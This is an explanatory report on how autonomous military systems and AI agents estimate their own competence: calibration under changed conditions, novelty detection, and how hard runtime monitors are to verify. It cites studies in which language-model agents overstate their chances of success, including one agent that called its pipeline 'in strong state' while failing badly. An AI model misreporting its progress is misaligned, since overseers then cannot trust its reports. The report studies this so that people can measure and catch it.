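Outcome assessment begins with simulated runs. Each run ends with a result *z*, and the user sets a minimum acceptable result *z*\*. Let *G* be the average amount by which results exceed the minimum, counting zero for runs that fall short. Let *L* be the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that reach the minimum. In its simplest form, the score is:

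outcome score = (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

The score runs from −1, when every result falls below the minimum, to 1, when every result exceeds it. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, the result is equally likely to be −5 or 25 and the minimum is 0, so *G* is 12.5, *L* is 2.5 and the score is 10/15, or about 0.67.

In a hypothetical test, a commander needs the drone to find at least nine of the twelve vehicles on a road. It finds eleven in 60 per cent of simulated patrols, nine in 20 per cent and four in 20 per cent. *G* is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and *L* is 0.2 × 5, or 1.0. The score is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09.

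The drone meets the commander's standard on 80 per cent of these patrols, yet its score is only 0.09, close to zero, because the bad patrols fall so far short. The robots in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) reported such scores in words, and would have reported 0.09 as "fair" confidence. A commander who took 0.09 for a 9 per cent chance of success would be badly misled. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish self-confidence from the probability of success. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they suggest using the odds of success, which convert directly into a probability.

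The score can also hide risk. Equal chances of gaining or losing one point give a score of zero, and so do equal chances of gaining or losing 100. Many small gains can produce a high score despite a very rare disaster.

Israelsen and colleagues illustrated the framework with a simulated doughnut lorry trying to reach its customer before a motorcycle gang caught it. They ran 1,000 simulations on each of three road maps, and the outcome score was higher on maps with more escape routes.

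To judge solver quality, the researchers compared the lorry's planner with a "trusted" planner that searched further ahead. Running the trusted planner on every new map would take too long, so they trained a neural network on 341 maps to predict how well the trusted planner would do. Direct comparisons on two maps showed why measuring solver quality is useful. On a map with 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as the trusted one. On a map with 45 junctions, a planner that looked ten steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead, which a supervisor who had seen the lorry do well in a small town would have had no reason to expect.

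Some evidence also suggests that the scores help people. In an earlier simulation study, 255 people recruited online decided whether to let the lorry leave. Those who saw both scores completed more deliveries on average than those in the other groups.

The framework fits the drone's route planning better than its search for vehicles. Israelsen and colleagues assess decisions and largely assume that perception is reliable, but the drone's main weakness is that it may mistake a lorry for a shed. Its simulated patrols would need a realistic account of when the vision model makes mistakes, which its developers don't have.

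### Reassessing during the task

An estimate made before take-off can be out of date within minutes. Repeating the simulations continuously would keep it current but might take more computing power than a small aircraft has. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, describe a cheaper method, also funded by DARPA:

1. Before the mission, the software simulates the task, reports its confidence and stores what it expects to observe at each moment.
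2. During the mission, it compares each observation with the stored prediction.
3. If they differ too much, it simulates the rest of the task from the present position, using what it has learned, and reports a new estimate.

The software decides what is "too much" by calculating a surprise index, the probability of an observation less likely than the one it has made. Suppose it predicts that the drone's battery will be at 80 per cent after ten minutes, and its predictions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. A reading of 74 per cent, three standard deviations away, gives a surprise index of about 0.003. This is well below the threshold of 0.05 that Conlon and colleagues used, so the software would reassess the patrol.

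In a test of the method, a simulated robot chose one of three delivery points on a grid with craters and dust. It attempted 100 deliveries in each condition. When the obstacles stayed still, reassessing did no better than a single estimate before departure, and both did better than choosing a destination at random. When the obstacles moved during the trip, reassessing led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative.

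That result supports updating the estimate, but the test conditions favored the robot. Its world model was a copy of the simulation that lacked only the obstacles the robot had not yet seen, and its sensors detected those obstacles from a distance.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, applied the method to a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. They scored how well the robot's observations matched its predictions, from 0 for no match to 1 for a close match, and ran each condition 20 times in simulation and 20 times on the robot. In simulation, they replaced the sandbags with a patch of ground that slowed the robot and disturbed its speed.

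| Condition | Average score in simulation | Average score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground or sandbags that the robot knew about | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground or sandbags that it did not know about | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle across the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The scores fell in the right order, but they fell much less on the real robot. Real sandbags lowered the average score only to 0.60, so a trigger set at 0.05 would have detected them only if the score briefly dropped far below that average.

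Lowering the trigger reduces unnecessary reassessments but misses more changes. Each comparison in the simulated tests took about 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds because it ran a detailed simulator ten times. Even if the predictions are exactly right, a trigger of 0.05 will go off by chance on about 5 per cent of checks. A drone that checked one measurement every second would have about 30 false alarms in a ten-minute patrol. Designers can widen the range of predictions to avoid these false alarms, but the system then detects fewer real changes.

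In ten demonstrations, a box blocked the robot's path, the software reported "very bad confidence" and a supervisor steered the robot around the box by remote control. Once the supervisor returned control, the software reported "very good confidence" and the robot finished the trip. The supervisor was one of the researchers and could see through the robot's camera, so the demonstrations don't show whether the reports improved anyone's decisions. The robot also got its position from cameras around the room and recognised the box by a printed tag.

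The drone could use this method to notice an unexpected headwind or a draining battery. It could not compare the vehicles it found with those actually there, because nobody on patrol would know which vehicles were there. To estimate its success at finding lorries, it would have to rely on conditions it could observe, such as haze or darkness, and on its past error rate in similar conditions.

### Error rates by condition

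In the simplest version of this approach, testers measure how often the vision model succeeds in each condition, and software in flight works out which condition applies. If more than one condition is possible, the software averages their success rates, weighting each by the probability of that condition. Suppose the drone succeeds on 95 per cent of patrols in light haze and 50 per cent in thick haze, and the software estimates a 70 per cent chance of light haze and a 30 per cent chance of thick haze. The estimated chance of success is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 82 per cent.

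The defence company BAE Systems built a more elaborate version under CAML. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe a test on a simulated self-driving vehicle. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and used half of them to train a neural network to estimate the distance to obstacles. The vehicle had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres.

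A statistical method then grouped the images by the conditions that seemed to affect the network's performance, so engineers didn't have to name every condition in advance. It also grouped patterns of the network's internal activity into "strategies". If the network used a strategy in the dark that it normally used only in sunshine, that would be a warning even if the distance estimate looked plausible. Other models predicted the network's strategy and accuracy from the conditions.

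| Measure | What BAE's engineers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Conditions affecting competence that the system identified | Above 95% |
| Correctness | Strategies it predicted correctly | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the likely mix of strategies |
| Fidelity | Performance estimates that fell in the expected range | 80% for a short summary of conditions, 99% with full detail |
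| Reliability | How often the vehicle met the operator's requirements | No figure reported |

These figures are promising but hard to interpret. Planer and Sierchio don't compare them with those of a simpler method or give the number of trials behind each. They measured the network's competence on its training images, where a network usually does better than on new ones. The drop in fidelity from 99 to 80 per cent matters because a commander is more likely to read the short summary. The missing figure would show whether acting on the estimates made the vehicle more dependable.

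Condition-based estimates are easy to explain. In a sample statement published by Defence Online, BAE's MindfuL software reports that a system has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 per cent accuracy, and recommends manual control. The numbers are illustrative, but including the number of trials is good practice. With 80 successes in 100 independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 71 and 87 per cent.

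### What the programme delivered

DARPA awarded four CAML contracts worth $20.9 million in total, according to StratML, an online collection of government plans. The contracts covered three years of research and one year of demonstrations. In *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, Keller named the contractors as SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems, and reported plans for demonstrations on military platforms.

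The clearest product is BAE Systems' MindfuL software. In July 2020, the company announced that it had delivered the software to DARPA as its first milestone (*MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust*, 2020). According to Aviation Today (2020), that version had a basic ability to detect environments a system had not been trained for. BAE Systems also said the software estimates the conditions that affect performance, the strategies in use and a competency score.

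The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) summarised the programme for testers in *CAML* (2023). DARPA's *CAML* now marks the programme as complete, but names no final product and no military service that took up the work. None of these records identifies a fielded system that uses its methods. A service could have adopted some of them without publicising it, but the published evidence is mostly simulations and a few laboratory trials.

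### Scoring the estimates

Suppose testers send the drone on 200 patrols over roads where they know the position of every vehicle. Before each patrol, the software estimates the drone's chance of meeting the commander's standard. In each row, the last two columns show what would happen if the drone declined every patrol with an estimate below that row's.

| Stated chance of success | Patrols | Successes | Actual success rate | Failures among patrols flown at this rating or higher | Successes lost by declining the rest |
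|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 | 95% | 4 of 80 (5%) | 68 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 22 of 140 (16%) | 26 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 42 of 180 (23%) | 6 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0 |

The ratings of 95 and 30 per cent are well calibrated, but the software is overconfident by 10 points at the two ratings between them. Testers can combine these gaps into a single calibration error by averaging them, weighted by the number of patrols at each rating. Half the patrols received ratings with a 10-point gap and half received ratings with no gap, so the error is 5 points.

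A low calibration error doesn't make a forecast useful. The drone succeeded on 144 of the 200 patrols, or 72 per cent. Software that gave 72 per cent before every patrol would have no calibration error, but it couldn't help a commander choose between a clear road and a foggy one. The Brier score is lower when forecasts also separate good patrols from bad. It is 0.158 for the ratings in the table and 0.202 for the constant forecast.

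Neither measure shows whether the drone performs well. If the drone failed every patrol and the software always predicted failure with certainty, the software would have a perfect Brier score of zero.

Commanders can use the ratings to decline tasks. If they accept only patrols rated at 95 per cent, the failure rate falls from 28 to 5 per cent, but they give up 68 patrols that would have succeeded. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a failed patrol does three times as much harm as a successful one does good, perhaps because troops drive into an ambush on a road the drone reported as clear. Flying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75 per cent.

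Under that rule, a commander who trusted the ratings would fly the patrols rated at 80 per cent. Those patrols succeed only 70 per cent of the time, so on average they do more harm than good. The same 10-point error would matter much less if the rating were far from the decision threshold.

Testers would also need more patrols to be sure the error was real. With 42 successes in 60 patrols, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 80 per cent, so the 80 per cent rating might still be right. Measuring the success rate at that one rating to within about 5 percentage points would take nearly 300 patrols.

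### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees how often a system's statements will be true, even if the underlying model is poor. Israelsen and colleagues mention Guyer and Dietterich's version for planning systems, which gives a calibrated probability that the total reward will fall within a range the user chooses.

The basic method uses a set of calibration cases that played no part in training. For the drone, it could work like this:

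1. Before each of 99 test patrols, the software predicts what share of the vehicles the drone will find.
2. Testers subtract the share it actually found. A positive answer means that the prediction was too high.
3. They put the 99 answers in order, from lowest to highest. To be right at least 90 per cent of the time, they take the 90th.
4. If the 90th answer is 12 points, the software subtracts 12 points from every later prediction and reports the result as a minimum.

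A prediction of 88 per cent would become "at least 76 per cent of the vehicles". The method works because, if the next patrol is of the same kind as the 99 before it, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99 errors. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, testers rank the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

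The vision model can be as complicated as its developers like, because the calculation uses only its predictions and the results. A poor model's errors make the statements weaker. If the 90th answer were 50 points, the software could give a true but nearly useless assurance covering only 38 per cent of the vehicles.

Stronger guarantees need more calibration cases. Nine patrols are enough for a guarantee of 90 per cent, but 99 per cent takes at least 99 patrols and 99.9 per cent at least 999. Conformal prediction is therefore still limited by the shortage of trials that makes rare failures hard to rule out.

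The guarantee is also an average over all patrols. If one patrol in ten takes place in snow, the minimum could be wrong on every snowy patrol and correct on all the others, and it would still be right 90 per cent of the time. Testers can calibrate separately for snow, but only if they have enough snowy patrols and the software can detect snow.

The guarantee holds only if the next patrol resembles the calibration patrols. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the old and new cases would not change how likely the data are. Patrols drawn at random from the same season and region might satisfy it. If testers calibrate the drone on summer roads and the commander sends it out in winter, or the enemy starts using a new kind of netting, the guarantee no longer applies, and the commander cannot tell this from the calculation.

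## How well self-assessment holds up in unfamiliar conditions

Self-assessment would help the Pentagon most in conditions that nobody tested. The drone's test record gives a commander a fair idea of what to expect on summer roads like those in the trials, but it is little help on the first winter patrol. The commander would then have to rely on the drone's own estimate of its reliability. But the developers fitted that estimate to the same kind of data as the vision model, so it may be wrong in the same conditions.

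Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) warned in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a model's accuracy on a test set can look too good because it relies on the assumption that most future data will resemble past data. A confidence estimate checked on the same test set relies on the same assumption.

### Why the estimate can share the model's blind spot

The software in the earlier example estimates the drone's chance of success from the haze, using a success rate of 95 per cent in light haze and 50 per cent in thick haze. It has never encountered snow, but the probabilities it assigns to light and thick haze must still add up to 1. If a white road leads it to assign thick haze a probability of 70 per cent, it will report a chance of success of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 64 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is unrelated to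 how often the vision model finds lorries in snow.

Correcting a model's confidence has a similar weakness. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number *T* before turning them into probabilities. With two possible labels, "lorry" and "shed", and a difference of *s* between their scores, the confidence is:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*/*T*))

A difference of 4 between scores gives 98 per cent confidence when *T* is 1 and 88 per cent when *T* is 2. Suppose developers set *T* to 2 because predictions with that difference are correct 88 per cent of the time on summer photographs. If such predictions are correct only half the time in snow, the drone will still report 88 per cent confidence. The developers could not have learned from the summer photographs that they needed a different *T*.

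### Calibration as conditions change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of how well confidence estimates hold up under distribution shift. They distorted pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the median calibration error across the distorted versions was 12.7 percentage points with no correction, 4.9 with temperature scaling, and 3.7 with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. In the worst quarter of cases, the errors were at least 28.8, 18.0 and 11.0 points respectively. Calibration worsened with every method as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary test pictures usually did not carry over to distorted ones.

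More recent work on overhead images is closer to the drone's job. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. They added a simple classifier to each encoder to name the type of scene in four collections of satellite and aerial images (ADVANCE, m-EuroSAT, RESISC45 and So2Sat). They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

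| Condition | Average accuracy at level 3 | Average accuracy at level 5 | Calibration error at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% | Above 20 points for 15 of 16 encoders |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% | Above 60 points for 7 of 16 |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% | Below 20 points for 13 of 16 |

On clean images, average accuracy was 84 per cent and the calibration error was about 4 points. In unfamiliar conditions, nearly all the calibration errors were in the dangerous direction, with confidence too high. Withholding the least confident predictions did not solve the problem, because many wrong answers had high confidence. Temperature scaling didn't solve it either. A more complex classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

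Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest a possible reason, based on a set of correlations. When cloud or noise degraded an image, these encoders' output changed relatively little, so the classifier's confidence also changed little, even though the information it needed was gone.

Testers can't avoid the problem by picking the model that is best calibrated on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration on clean images and again under level 3 cloud, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

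Other results are more encouraging. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes of conditions, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location. Models adapted from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles also helped. For single models, it helped to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary pictures. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in familiar conditions.

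*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current vision models stayed well calibrated even on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, while older models' calibration worsened, as expected. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 55 points for uncorrected models trained on photographs and tested on sketches. A new correction often reduced the error to below 15 points.

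These findings conflict less than they seem to. The overhead study kept each encoder fixed and trained only a small classifier on it, so the models in each ensemble shared an encoder and probably many mistakes. Roschewitz and colleagues combined models that differed more. The heaviest artificial cloud also covers the whole picture, which is harsher than a change of scanner. The drone's developers could expect a modern, well-built ensemble to do better than the figures in the table. They could not know how much better it would do in snow without labelled photographs of lorries in snow, and once they had those, snow would no longer be an untested condition.

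### Can software recognise that an input is unfamiliar?

If a drone can't estimate its chance of success in snow, it might at least detect that snow is new and turn back. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. This is hard because developers have examples only of familiar inputs, and the detector has to separate those from inputs nobody has collected.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* and proved that no method can succeed against every possible shift. They count a problem as learnable if some method gets as close as anyone likes to the best available detector once it has enough familiar examples. If a share α of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, a simple version of the detector's error is:

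error = (1 − α) × share of familiar inputs flagged + α × share of unfamiliar inputs missed

A small example shows why more data may not help. Suppose half the drone's images come from summer and half from winter, so α is 0.5, and dull grey roads make up 10 per cent of the summer images. Grey roads make up half the winter images in a mild winter and none in a snowy one. Flagging every grey road adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, to the error in either winter. Accepting them adds 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, in the mild winter and nothing in the snowy one. The best detector would flag grey roads in a mild winter and accept them in a snowy one. The developers have only summer photographs, which are the same in both cases, so more of them would not show which rule to use.

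The trouble in that example is overlap, because the same picture could come from either season. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can fail even without overlap. They showed that a common type of neural network can learn detection across all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but the number is so large that this helps little in practice. They also found conditions in which detection can work, for instance when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They concluded that designers need different detectors for different situations.

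In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argued that earlier theory was too pessimistic. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that a method may collect examples until it has enough, even if nobody can say beforehand how many it will need. Knowing only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap was still not enough for detection, but some further assumptions made it possible.

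| What the designer can assume | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | Not in general |
| A fixed minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the frequency of one kind varies smoothly from place to place | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region without holes or dents | Not with two or more measurements per input |
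| As in the row above, and the familiar inputs are spread continuously through the region | Yes, but nobody can state the number of examples in advance |

The minimum distance makes a simple detector possible. If no unfamiliar input lies within a distance τ of a familiar one, the software can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as training examples fill the familiar region.

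The drone's detector depends on unfamiliar inputs differing from familiar ones. That assumption may be reasonable for snow, smoke or a broken lens. It is much less reasonable for camouflage, because an enemy who wants to hide a lorry will try to make the picture look like ordinary empty ground.

### Unfamiliar conditions and actual failures

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise some false alarms and miss some failures. Suppose the drone flies over a salt flat for the first time. The white ground resembles nothing in its training photographs, so the alarm goes off, but dark lorries stand out against the salt and the vision model finds every one. The next day the drone passes a farmyard like thousands in its training photographs. A lorry with a rusty flat roof is parked at the end of a row of sheds with similar roofs, and the model mistakes it for another shed. The alarm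 stays off because the scene is familiar.

Suppose the vision model is given 1,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar, and it gets 70 of the unfamiliar images right and 45 of the 900 familiar ones wrong. A perfect novelty alarm would go off for all 100 unfamiliar images, and 70 of those alarms would be unnecessary. It would also miss 45 of the model's 75 errors, or 60 per cent, because they were on familiar images.

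An input can also be an unusual example of a familiar category. *OODBench* (2026) tested models that combine vision and language on 40,000 pairs, each made up of an unusual object and its category. The models performed notably worse even when the category was common. A monitor that checked only whether the drone was looking at a known kind of object would therefore accept an unusual lorry.

### Failure alarms on robots

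*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a monitor that tries to predict failure directly in robot arms that learn by imitating people. It scores how unusual the robot's situation looks and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit that changes during the task. The paper reports that the monitor could detect kinds of failure it had not encountered before. This matters to the military because nobody can collect examples of every way a drone might fail.

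*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its alarm limit by applying conformal prediction to the highest warning score in each calibration trial, so that 90 per cent of those trials never exceed the limit. This controls how often ordinary trials raise an alarm, but it doesn't show how many failures will go unnoticed. To measure that, researchers have to make robots fail and count the failures that raise no alarm.

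They also have to measure when the alarm comes. A warning is useless after a robot arm has dropped a glass, but detection time alone can mislead. The paper points out that a monitor that raises the alarm at the start of every trial has an excellent detection time and no practical use. For the drone, a warning would have to come before the operator passed on the report that the road was clear to be useful.

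### What language models predict about their own work

The Pentagon now also uses language models, including agents that carry out long tasks by searching, writing code and using other software. Researchers can ask such a model to estimate its chance of success, then compare the estimate with the result.

Besides overconfidence, studies of self-assessment usually measure AUROC, a ranking score that gives the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

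In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after inspecting the finished work.

| Model | Average prediction after inspection | Actual success rate | Ranking score before the work | Ranking score after inspection |
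|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work didn't improve the rankings and may have made them worse, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking answer distracted the agents from how hard the task was. Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for the GPT model it lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, and a simple statistical correction worked better.

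That correction requires knowing the success rate on similar tasks, which can vary greatly with task length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that the success rate of GPT-5 variants on simulated physical tasks fell from 93 per cent on the shortest to 7 per cent on the longest. A correction fitted to short tasks would leave the model badly overconfident on long ones.

An agent can also remain confident despite plain evidence that it is failing. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes one agent that was trying to improve a learning method and wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was supposed to beat.

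Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of about 500 programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only one model became substantially less so. Only four models' estimates separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than at the start. Models designed to reason at length did no better than the others.

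In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. Half the tasks were beyond the model's ability. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, cut back to accepting about half the contracts, and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models' choices made sense given their estimates of their own chances of success, so bad estimates caused most of the bad decisions and would also mislead a commander who relied on them.

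A model's confidence can work well as a self-assessment once a task is over, but it is less reliable during the task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three sets of difficult research questions, two of which required long web searches. The confidence that models stated with their final answers had an average ranking score of 0.85. Halfway through the work, no measure of confidence scored above 0.60, and even 90 per cent of the way through, none reached 0.70.

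Li and colleagues trace this to changes of approach. On one set of questions, 87 per cent of attempts included at least one change, and the average was 8.5. A low confidence estimate halfway through often applied to a line of search that the agent later dropped. They recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. That is sensible for a web search, but a drone that has already flown into fog cannot restart its patrol in clear weather.

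The score of 0.85 is also much higher than any score Kaddour and colleagues found for finished programs. The type of task may explain part of the difference. An agent can check a name against the clues in a question, but a fault in a program may stay hidden until someone runs the right test.

Training can improve the estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model when its stated confidence matched the final result of a whole task. On recorded household tasks, text games and online shopping, its ranking scores rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. When the model carried out the household tasks itself, training cut its calibration error from 42 points to below 12.

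How far the task had progressed and how much the model had written explain part of the gain. A formula that used only these two factors scored between 0.79 and 0.86, as well as or better than the trained model on two of the three sets. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, so it had learned something more. But he trained and tested a separate version for each kind of task, so the results show that a model can learn to predict its failures on familiar kinds of work, but not whether it could do so on unfamiliar ones.

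### Evidence from outside the model

A partial warning still has some value. If the drone turns back from half the patrols on which it would have failed, troops receive fewer false reports, and an unnecessary return does little harm.

The drone could also use evidence that doesn't come from its vision model. A thermometer and a weather report can indicate snow even if the model detects nothing unusual in the camera's pictures. An infrared camera may show the warm engine of a lorry hidden under netting, although it could miss a lorry that has been parked all night. Lehmann and colleagues describe SHRUG-FM, a system for mapping floods, landslides and burnt land. It combines physical measurements of an area with signs from inside the model that the input is unfamiliar or the prediction uncertain, and it produces no map where those signals suggest the map would be unreliable.

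For language agents, the equivalent is a separate checker. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a small model can find the step at which a long task went wrong. But using a different model does not always provide an independent check. Kaddour and colleagues had three models, each from a different company, predict success from the task alone. All three agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. Having three such models vote on whether to trust an agent would have added very little.

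The alternative to a machine's self-assessment is often a person's, and people misjudge their competence too. Barkan and colleagues cite research in which language models predicted their own accuracy on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better. They also cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated, though a few are very well calibrated. An experienced drone operator might be one of the few who can judge when snow has made the camera useless, but tests with quiz questions can't establish whether that is true.

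## Whether checking the monitor is easier than checking the system

Neither operators nor machines assess their own competence well enough to be trusted without evidence, so testers must measure how often a monitor's warnings are right. A monitor makes the testers' job easier only if checking it takes less work than checking the system it monitors.

The calculation needs two numbers. Let *p* be the share of missions on which the system fails, and *m* the monitor's miss rate, the share of those failures for which it gives no alarm in time. Then:

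undetected failure rate = *p* × *m*

This multiplication is always valid because *m* includes only missions on which the system really failed. Testers make a mistake if they measure *m* on something else, such as failures that are easier to notice than the real ones.

### Why ordinary trials save nothing

Suppose the surveillance drone gives a wrong report on one patrol in 100, and its commander can accept one undetected wrong report in 10,000 patrols. The monitor may then miss at most one wrong report in 100. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 300 trials without a miss, since the number of trials needed to rule out a miss rate is about three divided by that rate. Only patrols with a wrong report count as trials, because the others don't test whether the monitor catches errors. At one wrong report per 100 patrols, the testers must fly about 30,000 patrols to get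 300 trials.

They could instead treat the drone and its monitor as one machine and count undetected failures. Showing that these occur on fewer than one patrol in 10,000 also takes about 30,000 patrols.

The numbers match because testers need about 3/*m* failures and must fly 1/*p* patrols to see each one, so the total is 3/(*pm*), or three divided by the target rate. A better or worse drone changes the two factors but not their product.

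| Drone's failure rate | Highest acceptable miss rate | Failures the monitor must catch without a miss | Patrols needed to see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 29,950 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 29,000 |

A drone with no monitor would have to reach one failure in 10,000 by itself, and testing that would take 29,956 patrols. At ten flights a day, any of these test programmes would last about eight years.

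If engineers rely on ordinary trials alone, the monitor needs as much testing as the drone would have needed without it. The monitor may still be worth building, because engineers may find it easier to make a fairly good drone and a fairly good monitor than to make one excellent drone. But proving that they had succeeded would not take fewer trials. To reduce the number of trials, they need to make failures occur more often than in normal use, or find evidence that doesn't come from trials.

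### Provoking failures

Testers can provoke failures instead of waiting for them, by flying the drone in fog, parking lorries under netting or scratching the lens. If half of these flights end in failure, collecting the 300 failures takes 600 flights, a fiftieth of the original number. Simulation can produce failures faster still.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test monitors for a vision model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They started with 2,212 computer-generated images and applied fog, extra brightness, noise and two kinds of blur separately to each one, at three strengths. This gave them 33,180 more images without any flights. They left out the collection's footage of real landings because the model had trained only on generated images. The experiment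 therefore doesn't show whether the monitors would detect real fog.

Provoked failures are useful for testing a monitor only if they resemble the failures that occur in service. Suppose the drone's testers use bad weather to provoke 300 failures, and the monitor catches them all. In service, one failure in ten happens on a clear day because a lorry looks like a shed, and the monitor misses half of those. The monitor therefore misses at least 5 per cent of all failures in service. As a result, the drone gives an undetected wrong report on at least one patrol in 2,000, which is five times the commander's limit.

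Testers can allow for some mismatch. Suppose they are confident that no kind of failure is more than three times as common in service as in their tests, and that the monitor handles provoked and real failures of the same kind equally well. The real miss rate then can't exceed three times the tested one, so they would need to show a tested miss rate below one in 300. That takes about 900 provoked failures, which is still far less work than 30,000 patrols. This allowance doesn't cover kinds of failure that are missing from the tests.

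Neema sought simulations for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme to provoke unexpected behaviour, and these could narrow that gap. A trusted backup also helps on real flights. The Department of Defense notes in its autonomy guidebook that runtime assurance makes tests safer, which allows more aggressive exploratory testing. Testers could therefore rely on a monitor that is easy to verify, such as one for the airspace limit, while they provoke failures to measure another that is hard to verify.

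### Properties simple enough to prove

Engineers don't need 300 failures to check a monitor if they can prove it correct, because a proof covers every input. For example, they can prove that a short program raises the alarm whenever the drone's measured position comes too close to a line on a map. They still have to show by testing that the measurements are accurate.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that traditional software can check the results of some tasks that require AI. For example, a learned planner might search millions of routes to find a good patrol, and a few lines of ordinary code could then confirm that the route stays in permitted airspace and that the fuel will last. The code can't confirm that the route is the best, but a mediocre route does little harm.

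Monitors can enforce only some kinds of rule. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) explains that a monitor can enforce a rule that something bad never happens, but not a promise that something good will eventually happen, because it could always still happen later. Engineers can often solve this by adding a deadline. For example, a monitor can check the rule "the drone will photograph the whole road by half past three". A deadline doesn't help with "the drone will find every lorry", because nothing on board can supply the true number of lorries.

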